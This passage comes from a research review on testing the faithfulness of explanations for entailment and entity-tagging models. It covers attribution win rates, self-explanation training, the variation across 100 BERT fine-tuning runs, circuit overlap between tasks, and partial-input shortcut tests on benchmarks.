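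| Explanation on e-SNLI | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradients | 97.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Attention looks like a good explanation of Llama 3.2 under deletion, but it does worse than random words under replacement. Replacement can also mislead, because the new words can introduce evidence for another label. A result that holds under both tests, as it does for Qwen, is more convincing than one that holds under only one.

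Comparing explanations with random sets of words also reveals failures that would not be visible from a raw score. The explanation did worse than random words under deletion in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Gradients in GPT-2, for instance, had a win rate of 29.5% on e-SNLI.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that match the human marks on e-SNLI have higher win rates. In three models, the absolute correlation was below 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a small correlation, but matching the human marks clearly didn't help predict faithfulness here.

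### Written explanations from language models

A language model can explain its answer in its own words instead of choosing words from the input, but this kind of explanation is harder to test because there is nothing specific to delete. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes one way round this, in which the model explains itself by editing the input. The model rewrites the input so that its own answer should change, then answers the rewritten version in a separate session. If the answer doesn't change, the explanation was wrong about the model. The results varied with the model, the type of explanation and the task.

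Larger models now give much more faithful explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness on e-SNLI rises with model size from 0.198 to 0.885 in the LLaMA family and from 0.514 to 0.936 in the Qwen family. Each doubling in size is associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

Skill at NLI alone could explain much of this rise. To pass, a model has to write a hypothesis that deserves a different label and then label it correctly. A model that is good at NLI can do both without access to the reasons for its first answer.

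Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used a test that is harder for a model to pass on ability alone. They inserted a word or phrase into the input and recorded whether the model's answer changed and whether its new explanation mentioned the insertion. If adding "dusty" to "A man is touching a truck" changes the answer from "entailment" to "neutral", the explanation should mention "dusty". If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

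The score is the correlation between the two records. Suppose 50 insertions change the answer and 50 do not, and the explanations mention 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. The correlation is then

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6.

A model would gain nothing by mentioning every insertion, because its mentions would be unrelated to the changes. Insertion also keeps the sentence whole. Cheah and colleagues had a language model select the most natural version.

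Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B scored near zero at first. Cheah and colleagues trained them on e-SNLI and a dataset of questions about social situations, rewarding them whenever mention and influence matched. Scores rose to as high as 0.664 on test questions from these datasets and 0.691 on a dataset not used in training.

Training the models to predict which insertions would change their answers also worked, with correlations above 0.66, but their explanations still left those insertions out. Learning to identify an influence therefore didn't lead the models to mention it. The training also carried over poorly between types of insertion. After training on random words, Llama improved somewhat on phrases that express the user's opinion, but Qwen didn't improve at all.

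A high score means that explanations mention one known influence when it affects the answer and omit it when it doesn't. An explanation could mention "dusty" and still misstate everything else that led to the answer. Cheah and colleagues use the effect on the answer as a proxy for the model's internal computation, which they do not examine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear whether current measures capture faithfulness or only consistency among a model's outputs.

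### Models that need no separate explanation

A simple enough model avoids the problem because its calculation is the explanation. Torres-Moreno and colleagues built an entailment model from hand-specified features, each with a fixed weight, and the model adds up the weighted features to get a score. Its accuracy on SICK is 96% for entailment and contradiction pairs but falls to 83% when neutral pairs are included.

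One of the model's mistakes could be traced to its cause without deleting words or guessing. The premise is "A woman in a red dress is putting away an instrument", and in the hypothesis she is playing it. The correct label is contradiction, but the model gave entailment a probability of 0.995. The score starts from an average of 1.12, and the features raise it to 5.34, which corresponds to 1 / (1 + e^−5.34) = 0.995. The largest contribution, 1.41, comes from a feature that matches related words across the sentences. Torres-Moreno and colleagues traced the error to ConceptNet, the database that supplies the word relations, because it treats "instrument" and "playing" as synonyms.

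Removing features is also more informative here because each one has a definition. Removing the features based on word relations lowered accuracy across all three labels from 82.8% to 78.2%, and F1 on contradictions from 81.2 to 66.1. The model therefore depends on those relations most for detecting opposites, as natural logic would suggest.

These explanations apply only to this model, and some of its features are hard to understand. For a sentence pair about a motorcyclist on a road, the largest contribution, 1.15, came from the entropy of a table of word similarities after the more specific terms were removed. This describes exactly what the model computed, but few readers would recognise it as a reason.

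## Do the findings carry over to other data, models and tasks?

Most researchers who look inside an entailment model or a tagger hope to learn something about language networks in general, not just about that one model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when a claim about one model's mechanism should hold for another. The hope depends on three premises:

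1. The method recovers structure that matters for the task.
2. Other tasks need the same kind of knowledge.
3. What researchers find in one model recurs in others.

A method may work on other data, models and tasks even if the finding it produced doesn't hold there, just as a thermometer works in both Oslo and Cairo, though you can't infer the temperature in Cairo from a reading taken in Oslo.

The first premise is only partly true of NLI and NER. BERT matched natural logic on only a small part of MoNLI, and the neuron pathways hardly matched any known property. Even a result that other researchers can reproduce may have two interpretations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that might use gender directly or might use a person's profession as a stand-in for it. Repeating the experiment can't show which interpretation is right,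 because both fit the result. Researchers would have to test the model on unfamiliar data for which the two interpretations predict different outputs.

### A hundred runs of one model

The third premise can fail even for copies of the same network. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small output layer. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the HANS rows cover only pairs on which the word-overlap heuristics fail.

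| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| of which subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| of which passive premises | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

On MultiNLI, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS, some runs often recognised that there was no entailment in pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", while others never did. The BERT in the original HANS study got every such pair wrong, as did the worst of these runs. All the runs did badly on the passives, where none scored above 4%.

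A researcher who studies one fine-tuned BERT could find a mechanism for subjects and objects that the next run lacks, and the MultiNLI scores would not show the difference. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can end at many almost equally good points and that the choice among them is random. They expect more variation if researchers also repeated the pretraining.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether MultiNLI data alone could reveal which runs would do badly on HANS. They mixed the weights of two runs, A and B, in varying proportions and measured the loss L, which is higher the worse a model's predictions are:

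barrier = highest value of L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)], for α between 0 and 1.

If A and B both have a loss of 0.4 and the half-and-half mixture has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.5. Two runs with no barrier between them lie in the same "basin" of low loss. The researchers sorted the runs into basins using the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two runs.

The 100 runs fell into two groups. The 12 runs in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the lexical-overlap pairs and the other 88 averaged 30.1%, although their MultiNLI averages were close (83.9% and 84.4%). The larger group was also weak at inference, but its runs tended to follow the constituent heuristic, which at least requires recognising a clause. The smaller group treated sentences more like unordered sets of words.

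*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting runs by HANS score and sorting them by basin as essentially equivalent, which is slightly too strong. HANS scores in the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 points, and runs near the boundary between the groups behaved more like those on the other side.

The researchers also applied the method to two other tasks. On a paraphrase task they again found two groups, but the gap between them was much smaller, with average F1 scores of 0.436 and 0.424 on the difficult test. On judgements of grammaticality, only one of 48 runs differed from the rest. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear groups on MultiNLI. Researchers can therefore measure barriers for other models and tasks, but the division into two strategies may be specific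 to BERT.

### Relatives and strangers

Sun and Toneva used their test for shared mechanisms to compare larger models of different sizes and families on name completion. The score is close to 1 when two models' mechanisms cannot be distinguished using their internal vectors. It averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families.

This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These results suggest that researchers can study a small model in place of a larger one from the same family, but that a result from BERT may not extend to Llama. However, the evidence covers only one task and two families, and the similarity within a family may not hold for entailment. For example, the operation subspaces for NLI had very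 different effects on the answers of the four models in that study.

### How much do circuits for different tasks share?

The second premise is that other tasks need the same kind of knowledge. Even if they do, a model might apply that knowledge through different components. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looked for circuits for ten tasks in five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and the other five concern its use, such as tracking which object is in which box.

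For each task, they estimated how much every connection between components affects the answer, then kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. They compared two circuits in two ways:

overlap = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

transfer = (score with only the other task's circuit − score on corrupted input) / (full model's score − score on corrupted input)

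If the full model scores 0.9, the corrupted run 0.1 and the borrowed circuit 0.5, the transfer is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|
| two tasks about form | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| two tasks about use | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| one of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Nearly all the overlaps are larger than expected by chance, but they are small, even between tasks about grammar. The main exception is a pair of almost identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country for a capital, with an overlap of 0.43. Differences in circuit size limit how large the overlaps can be. The circuit for verb agreement contains 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the one for questions about coloured objects contains 3.00%. If the first lay entirely inside the second, their overlap would be only 0.24.

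Much of what the circuits share is not specific to any task. Every circuit included all of the model's neuron layers, which process each position separately. Leaving out the connections common to all tasks shrank the circuits by roughly half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

The grammar tasks cluster together when compared by transfer, more clearly so when the circuits consist of whole components or single neurons. Hanna and colleagues consider transfer the more meaningful measure because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most. However, the median is 0.11, so the circuit for one grammar task usually recovers only about a ninth of the performance on another.

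Neither NLI nor NER is among the ten tasks, but two of the tasks test abilities close to those that natural logic uses. One requires the model to complete "Roses are a type of" with "flower", which is the word relation in MoNLI. The other tests whether the model accepts "ever" after "No customer" but not after "The customer", and "ever" mostly occurs in the downward monotone contexts that reverse entailment. If a model does entailment by combining these two abilities, its entailment circuit should overlap more with the circuits for these two tasks than with, say, the circuit for capitals. This comparison would test the second premise on knowledge that NLI researchers care about.

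### The pathway method on student essays

Fiacco and Rosé later took their method for finding groups of co-active neurons from entailment and entity tagging to a very different task. Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, examined four models that score student essays from 0 to 4, each for one trait: organisation, main idea, support or language. All four are fine-tuned versions of Longformer, an encoder for long texts. The procedure changed in two ways:

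- Independent component analysis replaced principal component analysis. It searches for combinations of neurons whose activity is as independent as possible, whereas principal components can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.
- The researchers compared the models in pairs. They pooled the components of two models and analysed them again, which gave functional groups that both models share or that only one has.

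They then correlated these groups with known features of the essays, which they had also combined into independent groups. The results were sensible. Of the feature groups that matched something in the organisation model, 41% concerned rhetorical structure, such as whether one passage gives evidence for another, compared with 23% for the main-idea model. The language model had the largest share of matches with word lists. All four models also had groups that correlated with simple statistics, most likely the number of paragraphs.

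Many groups correlated with the demographics of the students' schools, but this may reflect essay topics rather than bias, because some schools were the only source of essays on certain topics. The fixed phrases in the NLI stress tests caused a similar problem.

The sample size also affected the results. The organisation model had 119 components when the analysis used 407 essays and 66 when it used 144, so the number of components is not a fixed property of a model. In the smallest comparison, with 72 essays, the researchers counted any correlation above 0.2 as a match. Two unrelated quantities reach that level about 9% of the time in a sample of this size, and the comparison involved 38 functional groups and 38 feature groups, so dozens of matches could arise by chance.

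The method runs on a transformer and a new task, and it produces reasonable guesses about what each model responds to. But Fiacco and colleagues report only correlations, as in the earlier work, and did not alter any group to see whether the score changed. Their findings don't depend on what the entailment models or taggers had learned.

### Partial-input tests outside NLI

The hypothesis-only test has carried over better. The same reasoning applies to any task where part of the input should not be enough to give the answer. The test requires no theory of the network's internals, and the new task need not require the same knowledge as NLI.

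Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, applied it to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, using a version with 790 questions that each have one correct and one incorrect answer. Their classifier received six numerical features of each answer, without the question. These were the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the length, the average word length and the variety of words. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, while guessing would give 50%. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

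They then ran the same test on 13 other benchmarks. The table gives some of the results as AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Subject | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | invented answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | invented medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 0.715 |
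| MultiNLI | entailment | 0.641 |
| SNLI | entailment | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | everyday physical tasks | 0.509 |

HaluEval QA is easy for the classifier because its invented answers average 11.2 words, while its accurate ones average 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, includes 10,000 of these examples and has the same flaw.

A benchmark can score low on this test and still contain cues. SNLI scores only 0.591 because the six general features miss cues such as "sleeping", which a classifier that sees the words can use. A high score can also be misleading. Many TruthfulQA questions call for a denial, so negation is often part of a correct answer and not just a habit of the writers. Namjoo and colleagues removed the question pairs that most strengthened the cues, which left 476 pairs with an AUC of 0.528.

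Fact checking is closer to NLI. A model receives a claim and some evidence, and answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Earlier studies had shown that classifiers can partly solve FEVER, a large fact-checking benchmark, from the claim alone. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, looked for shortcuts in the evidence instead. Benchmark builders can create examples of insufficient evidence by leaving the evidence field empty, inserting an unrelated passage, or choosing a related passage that doesn't settle the claim.

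The researchers trained the same encoder, DeBERTa, on different versions of these examples from a scientific fact-checking dataset, then tested it on 54 difficult cases where people had confirmed that the evidence was related but insufficient.

| Insufficient evidence in training | Difficult cases recognised |
|---|---|
| a fixed "no evidence" placeholder | 0% |
| unrelated passages | 21.6% |
| passages cited for the claim that don't settle it | 67.9% |
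| related passages that share many words with the claim | 69.1% |

The model in the first row had a perfect F1 for this label when the test also used placeholders. On the difficult cases it mostly answered "supported", apparently because the evidence shared words with the claim, much as BERT does on HANS. Two other encoders failed in the same way. The language model Qwen2.5-7B did well on the difficult cases without training, but its performance also collapsed after fine-tuning on placeholders.

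The test carries over to other benchmarks, and the findings partly do too. Negation and word overlap are cues in several benchmarks, probably because people write denials and paraphrases in similar ways whatever the task. Researchers still have to measure the strength of each cue in each benchmark, since length hardly matters in one and is almost enough to predict the labels in another.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

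If researchers understand a mechanism, they should be able to predict what the model will do with unfamiliar input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with small transformers that classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

- Counting: the string has as many opening as closing brackets.
- Nesting: the counts are equal, and at no point have more brackets closed than opened.

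The string "(())" satisfies both rules, because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and no bracket closes before it opens. The string "())(" satisfies only the first, because its third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. The training data contained no strings like "())(", so models could reach perfect accuracy with either rule. The researchers trained 270 models, all at least 99% accurate on strings like those in the training data, and used strings like "())(" to find out which rule each had learned.

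Using only familiar strings, they looked for attention heads that separate the positions with too many closing brackets from the rest, and predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule, and the head was present in 68% of all models that did. In a second experiment, 79 models turned statements such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into questions. Of the models with a head that attended to the main verb's "does", 76% moved the right word to the front, and such a head was present in 85% of all models that did.

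The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention so that every position received equal weight, models with one type of head became worse at the nesting rule, but models with the more common type became better, so the more common heads had been hindering the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that this type is a side effect of learning to nest, or that it malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

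Flattening also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). So if intervening on a component changes nothing on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, that is weak evidence that the component is irrelevant to HANS. However, the bracket experiment had hundreds of comparable models and only a few possible rules, which the researchers knew in advance. Studies of real language lack these advantages.

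Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked with a real language model, mainly Llama 3 8B, and predicted whether each of its answers would be correct. Their best method reuses interchange interventions. For the name-completion task, it works like this:

1. On prompts that the model answers correctly, find the subspace that records whether the answer is the first or the second name.
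2. Run a new prompt and copy the contents of that subspace into several of the earlier prompts.
3. Check whether the model then picks the name in the corresponding position.
4. The more often it does, the more likely the answer to the new prompt is to be correct.

The table compares this with the model's own confidence and with a probe for correctness on the last word of the prompt. The numbers are AUCs for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The price task is to decide whether an item costs between two amounts.

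| Task | Confidence | Probe | Interchange test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar format | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, familiar format | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| MMLU, familiar format | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The probe is the best of the three methods on ordinary price questions, but its performance falls close to chance when the currency changes. The interchange test's performance drops much less. It gave the best predictions in eight of ten altered settings, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. Its advantage was smaller on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, where the researchers knew how the model handles the multiple-choice format but not how it answers questions from dozens of subjects.

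The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole model will follow, and a side effect of learning that rule can be a good sign of it. Huang and colleagues predict a single model's individual answers, so it helps to check the part of the model that produces them. In NLI, the work on basins resembles Li and colleagues' bracket study, because it predicts HANS behaviour from MultiNLI data across many runs. Huang and colleagues' approach would suit MoNLI, where a researcher could test whether the state that represents the word relation still works on sentences from a new source, and whether BERT's errors occur on the sentences where that state fails.

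### Narrow tasks, cheap controls

Findings from NLI and NER may not generalise, partly because the tasks are simple. A model choosing among three labels or four entity types can succeed using word cues, which would not be enough for writing a paragraph. The findings may also depend on the texts, which are mostly single English sentences, many from photo captions or 1996 news. The mention detector ToMMeR, for example, did far worse on Chinese text than on English news. Much of the evidence also comes from models trained for one task, where all the weights can serve a single output. In a general language model, the same component may serve many purposes, as the attention heads used for deduction seem to.

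The argument for using natural language inference and named entity recognition as test cases is that few other language tasks make it so easy to find out that an explanation is wrong. Researchers can isolate a known phenomenon in a pair of sentences and use a simple classifier to measure how well the cues alone predict the label. The essay study had no such controls, so the researchers had to examine the essays to judge whether a component tracked demographics or topics.

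The objections apply mainly to carrying findings over, and the two tasks are still useful for testing methods. For instance, the 100 fine-tuned BERT models are public, and a method meant to find how a network represents subjects and objects should be able to tell the run that scores 66% on swapped pairs from a run that scores zero. There is little reason to trust a method that fails this test on a model thousands of times larger. The test is easy, though, so a method that passes still has to be tested on the larger model.
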